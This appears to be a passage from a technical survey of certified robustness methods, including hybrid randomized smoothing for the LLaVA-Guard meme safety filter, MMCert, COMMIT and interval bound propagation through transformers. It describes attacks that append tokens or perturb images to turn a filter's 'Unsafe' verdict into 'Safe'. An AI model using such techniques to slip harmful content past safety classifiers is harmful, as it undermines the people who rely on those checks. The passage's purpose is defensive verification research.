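Delattre and colleagues give a more abstract version of this counterexample in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. In their example, the text also has two possible noisy versions, with ratios of 1 and a large number M. These ratios are impossible, because the probabilities under attack would add up to more than 1, but the argument works with one ratio below 1 and one above. The worst filter ranks noisy pairs by the product of the text ratio and the image ratio. It therefore accepts a high image ratio if the text ratio is low, and no pair of separate cut-offs for text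 and image can reproduce this.

A certifier can validly chain the two certificates by first calculating the share guaranteed after the text attack, 70% in the example, and then applying the image formula to that share instead of the original 80%. This gives 39.1%, which is correct but lower than necessary, because the calculation assumes one worst-case filter for the text attack and a different one for the image attack.

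### The hybrid theorem

Delattre and colleagues find the exact worst case for both attacks at once. Let γ(z) be the ratio for a noisy text z, and r the ℓ2 size of the image change. The worst filter labels a noisy pair harmful if the product of its two ratios is at most some cut-off t. That cut-off has to reproduce the measured share p_A on the original pair:

$$\sum_z P_{\text{original}}(z)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\right)=p_A .$$

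Each term is the probability of one noisy text, multiplied by the share of noisy images that the worst filter labels harmful alongside it. Once t is known, the guaranteed share on the attacked pair is

$$\sum_z P_{\text{attacked}}(z)\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\right).$$

In the two-word example with r = 0.8, the solution is t ≈ 1.43. The worst filter labels 91% of the noisy images harmful when the original word appears and 63% when the other word appears. The total is 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.63 ≈ 0.80, as required. After the attack, these shares fall to 71% and 32%, and the total falls to 0.4 × 0.71 + 0.6 × 0.32 ≈ 0.477.

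The first equation can be solved for the cut-off t because the image has Gaussian noise. With text alone, raising the cut-off in the example makes the share of harmful labels jump from 0 to 60% and then to 100%. No cut-off gives 80%, so the certifier has to split a group, as in the knapsack. With a noisy image attached, copies that show the same word have different ratios, because each has its own image ratio. The share of harmful labels then rises smoothly with t, and exactly one cut-off gives 80%. This simplifies the calculation but doesn't make the text more robust, because the knapsack already gives the best possible bound for text changes alone.

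The full procedure has five steps:

1. Add noise to the text and the image together, run the filter on many noisy pairs, and compute a lower bound on p_A.
2. Choose a text budget d and an image budget r, and sort the possible noisy texts into groups with equal ratios.
3. Find t by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
4. Compute the guaranteed share after the attack.
5. Certify the pair if that share is above τ, and search for the largest r that passes.

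Every attack that changes d tokens produces the same groups, so step 2 doesn't require trying possible attacks. Delattre and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed share can only fall as r grows, so checking the full image budget covers all smaller changes.

With masking, the equations reduce to a formula for the certified image radius:

$$R=\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A-1+\beta^d}{\beta^d}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\beta^d}\right)\right].$$

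When d = 0, this is the ordinary formula for images with a decision threshold of τ. The table covers the best possible case, in which the filter labels all 10,000 noisy pairs harmful, with σ = 1, β = 0.25, τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵ and 99% confidence. Random replacement with a large vocabulary gives almost the same figures.

| Changed tokens | Limit on guaranteed share | Image radius, chained certificates | Image radius, hybrid theorem |
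|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.22 | 7.22 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.23 | 6.47 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.37 | 5.62 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.75 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 1.21 | 3.45 |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.02% | none | none |

Compared with chaining, the hybrid theorem doubles the image radius for one changed token and nearly triples it for three to five. The certificates stop at five tokens. With six changed tokens, the noise hides all of them in only 0.02% of noisy pairs, but even after 10,000 unanimous votes, as many as 0.046% of noisy pairs could get a "safe" label.

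### The experiment on memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that serves as a safety filter. It receives a picture, a text and a written safety policy, and answers "Safe" or "Unsafe". These one-word answers make the votes easy to count without the judge model that free-text answers require. The policy stays the same throughout, and a denoiser cleans each noisy picture before the model receives it.

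The 400 test pairs come from Hateful Memes. Captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged without the picture were discarded. An image editor then removed the caption from each remaining picture, and pairs were kept only if the bare picture was "Safe" but the combination was "Unsafe". The attacker tries to turn the "Unsafe" verdict into "Safe" by appending tokens to the text, changing the picture within an ℓ2 budget, or both. The noise corrupts only the appended part of the text, so the original caption stays readable.

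| Method | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The hybrid image radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker can also append one token. The hybrid figure of 3.07 tokens is the largest text budget, so the two figures don't apply together. In a related test at σ = 1, the average image radius at each pair's largest certified text budget was 3.21.

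These averages come from a selected subset of 100 pairs for which at least one method that covers text certified something. If the subset came from all 400 pairs and the other 300 count as zero, the hybrid averages fall to about 0.94 for the image and 0.77 tokens for the text. Certified accuracy shows coverage more clearly. At σ = 0.5, it was 38% for an image budget of 0.5 combined with three appended tokens, and almost nothing could be certified with five or more.

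The results are much weaker if the attacker may change any token in the prompt. The average text budget falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. The noise also has to cover the whole caption, and at β = 0.25 and σ = 1 it cut the filter's accuracy to 33%, from 89% with image noise alone. No certificate should exist when a change to the text changes the correct label. For example, if replacing "love" with "hate" in a caption makes the image and caption together harmless, a filter that still labels them "Unsafe" is wrong.

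Increasing β raises the text budget but leaves fewer pairs certified:

| β | Pairs certified | Average largest text budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 41% | 8.00 |

The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/17, so this test may have used as few as 17 pairs. At β = 1 the noise replaces every appended token, so none of the attacker's text reaches the filter. The 8 is only the largest budget that Delattre and colleagues considered. Chen and colleagues warn that such a certificate can mislead, because a short addition such as "Do not answer this" can reasonably make a request harmless, and a filter that doesn't receive those words will still flag the request.

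Pairs that are unsafe only in combination are fairly rare in general collections. In MM-SafetyBench, a set of tests for multimodal models, 7.5% of the 1,680 samples met this criterion. Their average certified budgets were similar, at 3.37 for the image and 3.62 tokens for the text.

Certification took about 500 seconds per pair on one H100 processor with 10,000 noisy copies, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Running LLaVA-Guard took nearly all of the time, and the hybrid calculation took less than a second. Most of the extra time came from testing several text budgets separately. A faster version that covers them all in one pass took 44 seconds, but its average image radius was 1.55, compared with 2.07 for the full method.

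### What the low threshold does

Much of the size of Delattre and colleagues' certificates comes from τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵, a value they took from Chen and colleagues. For image noise alone, this τ adds 3.91σ to the certified radius that a majority vote would give. At σ = 1, a pair identified as unsafe in only half of its noisy copies gets a radius of 3.91 instead of zero.

The average image radius of 3.99 must come from σ = 1, because even a unanimous vote can't give more than 3.61 at σ = 0.5. Subtracting 3.91 leaves 0.08. The average under a majority vote would be somewhat higher than that, because pairs below one half would count as zero instead of negative, but it couldn't exceed about 1.8. For combined attacks, a majority vote would certify nothing at β = 0.25, because a single appended token limits the guaranteed share to 25%. These radii therefore aren't comparable with the ImageNet radii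 in earlier sections, which are for a majority vote.

A low threshold makes sense for a safety filter in principle, because missing a harmful pair may be much worse than flagging a harmless one. Erase-and-check also flags a prompt if a single version of it looks harmful. But a low threshold makes false alarms much more likely. If LLaVA-Guard labels a harmless pair unsafe on one noisy copy in 1,000, that rate is more than 20 times the threshold, and the smoothed filter flags the pair.

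Delattre and colleagues don't report how often this happens, which is the most important question about the system's usefulness. They mention checking that Gaussian noise alone does not cause "Unsafe" predictions, but give no numbers. Their table of accuracy under noise starts at 100% without noise, so it seems to cover only pairs that LLaVA-Guard already flags. Chen and colleagues calibrated τ with text prompts and a filter instructed to call unclear cases safe, and they say their calibration doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for new prompts. Delattre and colleagues' system uses a different filter and noisy pictures as well as text, so it needs its own calibration.

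That calibration takes more copies than the certificates do. If 10,000 copies produce no false alarm, this establishes, at 99% confidence, only that the false-alarm share for that pair is below 4.6×10⁻⁴, ten times the threshold τ. A running filter also needs more copies, because the certificate guarantees only that the share of "Unsafe" labels on an attacked pair stays above τ. If the share is just above τ, a filter that draws 10,000 copies will get no "Unsafe" label 63% of the time. To get at least one with 99% probability, it needs about 100,000 copies, which would take 26 minutes per pair at the speed of the image-only test.

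Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 pairs by adjusting the text and the picture in turn, within the certified budgets, and their results show how much the verdict depends on τ. On average, about 74% of the noisy copies of the attacked pairs were labelled "Safe". (They also describe this figure as the share of attempts that crossed the threshold, but then the attacks would have broken the certificate.) The certificates held because breaking one takes more than 99.995% "Safe" labels, whereas a majority vote would have let many of these harmful pairs through. The attacks were also a weak test of the certificate, because they estimated each share from 1,000 copies, far too few to detect whether the share not labelled "Safe" had fallen below one in 22,000.

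### Voting on small samples of the input

Another method, *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), covers several kinds of input by keeping a small, fixed number of randomly chosen elements from each, such as pixels or video frames, and deleting the rest. It repeats this many times and takes a vote among the model's answers. If the attacker has changed only a few elements, most of the samples contain none of them, so the model's answers on those samples can't change.

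For an input with n elements, of which the system keeps k and the attacker changes r, a sample misses every change with probability

$$\binom{n-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Wang and colleagues multiply these probabilities over all the inputs to get the overall chance O of missing every change. The attack can lower the leading class's share by at most 1 − O and raise the runner-up's by at most 1 − O, so the decision is safe if the lead is at least 2(1 − O), apart from a small rounding term.

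In one test, the method recognised emotions from video clips, keeping 5 of 108 picture frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames in each sample. If the attacker changes 8 frames of each kind, O is 0.61, so the winning emotion needs a lead of 78 percentage points. More than 40% of the test clips were correctly classified and certified against this attack. The comparison method, which samples from one pool combining both inputs, certified none. Sampling each input separately lets the operator keep a larger fraction of whichever is harder to attack.

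Certified accuracy dropped to zero at 10 changed frames of each kind. Certifying a clip at that budget requires a lead of 93 points, but Wang and colleagues drew only 100 samples per clip, too few to prove a lead above about 85 points even with a unanimous vote. More samples might certify some of these clips. The budget also covers a much larger share of the video than of the sound, since 10 picture frames are 9% of the video and 10 audio frames are about 0.01% of the sound. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who slightly changes every audio frame.

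The second task was to mark the road in a camera image combined with a depth image, and the method again outperformed the combined pool. Both tasks suit the method because the evidence is redundant. A face usually shows the same emotion in many frames, and a few thousand pixels can be enough to outline a road.

Memes are different because their meaning often depends on one or two words and a particular part of the picture. Delattre and colleagues tried this kind of sampling on about 100 pairs that LLaVA-Guard flagged when given the full text and image. Even when they kept half of the text tokens and half of the image patches, the average share of "Unsafe" labels fell to 12%, and they could not certify any of the pairs. Keeping one input whole and 20% of the other didn't help either.

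The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The paper reports that no pair was above the threshold, but an average of 12% is about 2,600 times τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵. The sampling method's threshold must therefore have been much higher than the hybrid method's, and was presumably one half. Wang and colleagues also trained their models on heavily sampled inputs, because accuracy is low without such training, but Delattre and colleagues mention none for LLaVA-Guard.

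A lower threshold wouldn't have been enough to certify the typical pair, though. If the system keeps half of the tokens, one changed token appears in half of the samples, so a certificate requires a share of "Unsafe" labels above 50%. If it keeps 5%, the share has to exceed 5%, but the measured average was 1.8%. Sampling also can't cover an ℓ2 budget that lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, because every sample would then contain changed pixels.

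### Cameras and laser scanners

Joint certificates are much easier when both inputs are continuous. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify systems that detect cars by combining a camera image with points from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They add Gaussian noise to both, with a separate standard deviation for each. Suppose an attack moves the image by a distance M₁ and the points by M₂, both in ℓ2. Dividing each distance by its own σ puts them on a common scale, and Pythagoras gives the total:

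$$s=\sqrt{\frac{M_1^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{M_2^2}{\sigma_2^2}} .$$

The ordinary proof for a single Gaussian input then applies, with s replacing ‖δ‖/σ. If both standard deviations are 0.25, an image shift of 0.15 and a point shift of 0.20 together give s = 1.

A detector outputs numbers, such as its confidence that there is a car, so Huang and colleagues take the median over noisy copies instead of a vote. After an attack with s = 1, the median confidence is still at least as high as the 16th percentile was before it.

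Huang and colleagues consider a physical attack in which the car in front turns by up to 30° or its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres. Such a movement changes the image and the points far too much for a single certificate, so they divide the range of movements into small intervals, 0.1° each for rotation, and certify each one. This assumes that the inputs change most at the ends of each interval, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

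The tests covered four detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each kind of movement. The table shows the share of scenes in which the detector provably reports the car with at least 80% confidence, and the share in which the overlap between the detector's box and the true box is provably above 50%.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn: detected | Turn: box | Distance: detected | Distance: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
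| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes detection more robust, but their results support this only for some designs. CLOCs is the only detector with any certified boxes over the full range of movements. FocalsConv also uses both sensors, and it always detected the turning car, but it did worse than the camera alone when the distance changed. Searching the same range of distances found a position in every scene at which the smoothed FocalsConv missed the car, so the failure isn't only due to a weak certificate.

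## Interval bounds through a multimodal transformer

Bound propagation uses a network's weights to compute a range of possible values at each layer, whereas randomized smoothing only samples the model's outputs. Bound propagation also handles ℓ∞ perturbations directly, without the √d conversion that smoothing needs. But the ranges usually widen from layer to layer, and nobody seems to have kept them narrow enough to certify robustness through a whole vision-language model.

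### Bounds on a linear layer

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the simplest method. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so if input i can move by up to r_i in either direction, the output can move by up to

$$r_{\text{out}}=\sum_i |w_i|\,r_i .$$

CLIP's image encoder starts with a layer like this. Each of its filters has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 weights, one for every value in a patch. If a filter has length 1 and all its weights are equal, each weight is 1/√588 ≈ 0.041 and they add up to 24.2. The output can then move by up to ±0.095 for a pixel budget of 1/255 and ±0.76 for 8/255. Random changes of one step (1/255) per value would mostly cancel and typically move the output by 0.004. An attacker can move it 24 times as far by changing every value by one step in the same direction.

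The range is exact for a single filter, because brightening the whole patch reaches its upper end. IBP's range can become too wide when the network combines filters. Suppose a second filter has the same weights, but with minus signs on the right half of the patch, so that it measures how much brighter the left half is than the right. Its range is also ±0.095. If a neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs, the right half cancels, so the neuron depends only on the left half and its true range is still ±0.095. IBP keeps only the two ranges and doesn't track that they depend on the same pixels, so it adds them and gets ±0.19. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the same example with two inputs instead of 588.

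This loss can compound with depth. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) discusses a classic case in which each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45° and shrinks it by about 15%. A rotated square only fits inside a larger upright square, so the interval box grows by 20% per step while the true set of values shrinks. After 24 steps, the number of layers in CLIP's large encoder, the true set is 2% of its original size and the box is 80 times its own.

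Trained networks can be almost as bad. Vorobyov and Ilyushin took digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer and replaced some of the tighter bounds inside them with interval bounds. The final bounds did not change in a two-layer network, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

### Linear relaxations, zonotopes and branch and bound

Between linear layers, a network applies an activation function to each number. The most common in verification research is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. IBP applies it to both ends of the range, so −0.5 to 2 becomes 0 to 2. (GELU, which many transformers use, dips slightly below zero before it rises, so the verifier also has to check the lowest point.)

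A tiny network shows what the tighter methods gain. It takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and returns the larger one, using a single ReLU:

$$\max(x,y)=y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y).$$

The true output range is 0 to 1. IBP puts x − y between −1 and 1, the ReLU between 0 and 1, and the sum between 0 and 2.

A linear relaxation carries linear functions of the input through the network instead of plain numbers. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

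$$\lambda z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1 .$$

In the example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = x − y gives an upper limit of (x + y + 1)/2 for the output, which is at most 1.5. Half of y cancels because the method keeps z as a function of x and y. α-CROWN refines the method by adjusting each neuron's slope λ with gradient steps to make the bounds as tight as it can.

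Zonotopes get a similar effect by writing each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. *AI²*, a verifier from 2018, used them on image classifiers, and *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats one of its examples. The inputs are 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃, and a linear layer computes twice the first minus the second. The result is 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃, which lies between −2 and 2, whereas intervals would give −3 to 3. Linear layers cause no loss of precision, but as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, a ReLU whose input may have either sign forces the method to over-approximate.

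Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, the ReLU passes x − y unchanged and the output is x. If x is smaller, the ReLU returns 0 and the output is y. The output ranges from 0 to 1 in both cases, so the combined bound is exact.

| Method | Output range |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 0 to 1.5 |
| Zonotope | 0 to 1.5 |
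| One split | 0 to 1 |

Verifying a network with k undecided ReLUs can require up to 2^k cases, though a good verifier settles most of them in groups. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, incorporates the case splits into its linear bounds and processes thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

Memory then becomes the bottleneck. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Computing linear bounds for 2,048 inputs at a time took 26.8 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed, but for deeper networks this version had to use interval bounds for some inner layers. A second version cut peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, the tunable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

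### One attention step

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies uncertain numbers together. To update one token, the model compares that token's query vector with every token's key vector to get a score for each. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

An attention score is the inner product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their dimension. If both vectors have 64 entries near 1 or −1, and each entry is uncertain by 0.06, then each product of two entries is uncertain by about 0.12, and the score by about 64 × 0.12 / 8 ≈ 1.

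Now suppose that all 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 have equal scores, so that each gets a weight of 1/576 ≈ 0.0017, and that every score is uncertain by ±1. A token's weight is highest when its own score rises by 1 and all the others fall by 1:

$$\frac{e}{e+575\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.0127 .$$

Only one token at a time can have this weight, but IBP allows all 576 to have it at once, so the upper limits add up to 7.3 and the lower limits to 0.14. If some entry of the value vectors is 1 for every token, the weighted average of that entry is always 1, yet IBP gives a range of 0.14 to 7.3. The upper limits add up to only 1.2 when the scores are uncertain by ±0.1, and to 237 when they are uncertain by ±3.

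Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that softmax weights change by at most half as much as the scores, measured in ℓ2. The excess width of the interval bounds comes from treating the weights as independent, not from softmax itself.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restores the missing constraint that attention weights sum to 1. In its smallest example, three weights have ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two tokens to have equal weight. But the lower limits add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token leads by 0.2. The method also keeps the product of query and key as an exact quadratic function of the input. On a small model, it certified the most-attended token about 28 percentage points more often than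 CROWN did, averaged over six budgets.

Other researchers have also worked on the inner products and softmax. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose adjustable linear bounds for the inner products. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, note that ordinary zonotopes describe softmax poorly, and that hybrid constrained zonotopes describe it well but have relied on solvers whose running time grows exponentially. They try to replace those solvers with a faster optimisation.

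Transformers also normalise each vector by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries, which is itself uncertain. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that a normalised entry can never exceed √(d − 1) in size, where d is the number of entries in the vector. For CLIP's 1,024 entries, the limit is ±32 for any picture. That limit stops the bounds from growing forever, but it is far too wide to certify anything.

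### Word swaps and pixel changes

Most early work on verifying transformers dealt with text. In 2019 Jia and colleagues certified models against word substitutions with IBP. For each position, the verifier draws a box around the vectors of the original word and its permitted synonyms, then propagates all the boxes together. Xie and Alanwar use the same construction with up to eight synonyms per word. A 20-word sentence then has up to 9²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁹ variants, and one pass covers them all. Shi and colleagues extended linear relaxations to transformers in 2020. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a type of zonotope that also handles budgets in norms other than ℓ∞.

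A word swap is much easier to verify than a pixel budget. If the attacker may replace one word with one of eight synonyms, the verifier can get an exact answer by running the model on all nine versions of the input. If it uses intervals instead, only one token is uncertain at the first layer. In the softmax example, having only one uncertain score among the 576 reduces the sum of the upper limits from 7.3 to 1.004.

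With a pixel budget, all 576 image tokens are uncertain from the start. If each pixel value can change by at most one brightness step, each patch has 3⁵⁸⁸ possible versions, too many to enumerate. Every attention score between two image tokens has an uncertain query and an uncertain key. The text tokens start with exact values, but those after the image attend to the image tokens in the language model's first attention layer and are uncertain from then on.

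### What verifiers can handle

The best public record of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verification tools on machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won, and Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came a close second. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on the tasks most relevant here. A refuted task is one where it found a counterexample.

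| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Time limit per task | Proved | Refuted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators, some with vision transformers | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min on average | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

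The difficulty of verification evidently depends less on the number of parameters than on how many inputs can change, by how much, and how many undecided neurons and products that leaves inside the network. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small vision transformers, yet the tool proved every VGG-16 property it was given. Some of those tasks involve only a single pixel.

The vision transformers are the models most similar to an image encoder. They classify CIFAR-10 pictures under a perturbation budget of 1/255, and their designers made them unusually easy to verify. They have two or three layers, three attention heads, and normalisation with fixed constants instead of the usual kind. Their accuracy on unmodified pictures is only about 60%. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this benchmark, left out pictures for which an attack succeeded or a simple linear relaxation was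 enough to verify them, so 123 out of 200 is the success rate on the harder cases and isn't a certified accuracy.

Another tool, ACT, is listed as having proved all 200, but that result deserves some suspicion. ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 tasks and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The scoring can expose a false proof only if someone produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images known to have one. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

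Of the two competition transformers, the one with more patches divides each picture into 16, which gives 256 scores per attention head. LLaVA-1.5's encoder uses 576 patches, which gives about 332,000 scores per head, and the encoder is only the first part of the system. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 has about 7 billion parameters, over 90,000 times as many as either competition network.

The competition also had a new benchmark called smart_turn_multimodal_2026. Both tools that scored on it found counterexamples for all 50 tasks within the limit of about 100 seconds per task, so it didn't test whether verifiers can prove that a property holds. The organisers haven't yet published a description of the network.

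### Training for tight intervals

Ordinary training does nothing to keep interval bounds narrow, so researchers add the bounds to the training objective. Each training step computes the interval bounds for a picture and its budget, calculates the loss from the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on all the others, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the correct class still has the highest score when these bounds are used as the scores, the picture has a certificate.

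Xie and Alanwar's analysis suggests why this reduces accuracy. For very small budgets, the width of the IBP bounds is a sum over all paths through the network from input to output, with every path's effect counted as positive even though paths with opposite effects cancel. Training can narrow the bounds only by weakening such paths, but comparing one feature with another often depends on this cancellation.

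Current methods relax this requirement by mixing the interval loss with the loss on adversarial images, and leave the rest of the proof to branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained this way, which the competition's benchmark designer describes as state of the art. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images.

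| Pictures and budget | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

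Ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, so the budget of 8/255 lowers accuracy by nearly 40 points even on unattacked pictures. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but given the last column, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may well be more robust, but the verifier couldn't prove it in time. Across all six networks, the verifier ran for the equivalent of about 35 days on pictures it never decided.

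Whether interval methods or smoothing do better depends on the size of the picture. On CIFAR-10, interval training's 66.0% at 2/255 is slightly above the 62.6% that Blum and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2020, and its 35.5% at 8/255 is far above anything in the early smoothing results. Smoothing does better on larger pictures. A perturbation of 1/255 on a full-size ImageNet picture fits inside an ℓ2 radius of 2, where Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 29.5% in 2022. Smoothing therefore certified a larger share of full-size pictures with 1,000 classes than interval training does of thumbnails with 200 classes.

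### What the theorems rule out

No theorem shows that interval bounds must fail on large networks. The classic universal approximation theorem shows that a neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, describes a later version in which the network can be built so that its interval bounds are also nearly exact. However, a network built this way is likely to be exponentially large.

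Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval analysis can't prove. This doesn't contradict the positive theorem, which lets the designer choose the network after seeing the task, because here the statement is chosen after the network is fixed.

Bounds from linear relaxations such as CROWN can also be loose, because these methods enclose each ReLU separately. For the earlier max(x, y) network, the upper bound was 1.5 instead of 1. Rearranging the ReLUs can't fix this for every box of inputs. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) gets exact bounds on all boxes, even with the tightest possible enclosure of each individual neuron.

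The theorem applies only to methods that handle one neuron at a time and never split the problem. It does not cover relaxations that bound several neurons jointly, or branch and bound, which needed one split in the example. The theorem also concerns exact bounds, whereas a certificate needs only bounds tight enough to separate the winning class from the other classes. For a vision-language model, practical limits such as memory, time and the growth of the ranges through dozens of attention layers matter long before the theoretical ones.

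### Attempts on language models and CLIP

As of late 2026, no published work appears to propagate interval bounds, linear relaxations or zonotopes through a full vision-language model, from pixels to answer. Certificates for full-size CLIP encoders, such as those of Xia and colleagues, come from smoothing. Seferis and colleagues also chose smoothing because, they write, most formal verification works only on models much smaller than those in practical use.

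The most ambitious attempts on pretrained language models involve GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019. Zhang and colleagues used its 124-million-parameter version and let every entry of every token's vector change slightly, within a set budget. They mainly asked whether an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, keeps attending most to the same token, rather than whether the model's answer stays the same. For one first-layer head that earlier research had linked to repeated names, they certified this on all 60 test sentences at a budget of 0.0005 and on 95% at 0.001, but the certificates failed at 0.002.

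For text, these budgets of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no other sentence that a user could type. Image vectors can vary almost continuously, so a budget this size would at least cover some real inputs.

The proof has a gap beyond the first layer. Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation, whose error they must bound. They have a rigorous formula for this, but their reported results use a tighter estimate from sampled inputs, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is reassuring, but a sampled estimate isn't a proof. On the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, the method took about 45 minutes per input and certified robustness in 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed to disprove it in 90.9%.

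Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify GPT-2 one layer at a time. They check how closely a simpler, more readable network imitates each layer when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. Verifiers don't yet scale to the full model, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate input set for each layer from sampled inputs instead of propagating one set through the layers. To combine the results into one proof, each layer's verified set must contain every output the previous layer can produce. The verified set at the sixth layer is about five times too small.

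State-space models such as Mamba, which Xie and Alanwar study, might suit interval bounds better than transformers do. These models read a text one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory. In the simplest case, the update multiplies each stored number by a factor a between 0 and 1 and adds something new. This step doesn't loosen the bounds, because it involves no rotation or change of sign. If each new contribution is uncertain by 0.01 and a = 0.9, the uncertainty in each stored number levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is. Computing the factors and the contributions still loosens the bounds, and the experiments used small models. When training included the new certificate, two of three Mamba models fell below 78% accuracy on clean text, while a simpler design stayed above 80% every time.

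Free text would be hard to certify even with tight bounds. To certify the wording of a 100-token answer, a verifier has to show that the chosen token outscores every other token in the vocabulary (about 32,000 in LLaVA) at every step, and that the model always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. A safety filter like LLaVA-Guard requires a proof about only one short verdict, so a small filter of this kind is a more realistic first candidate than a general assistant.

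## Networks built with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If this factor has a known limit for each layer, a certifier can bound the effect of a change through dozens of layers by tracking only the change's Euclidean length. Rotations preserve this length, although they widen interval bounds. When a network is designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, each certificate takes a single run of the network, with no noise or voting.

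### From a lead to a radius
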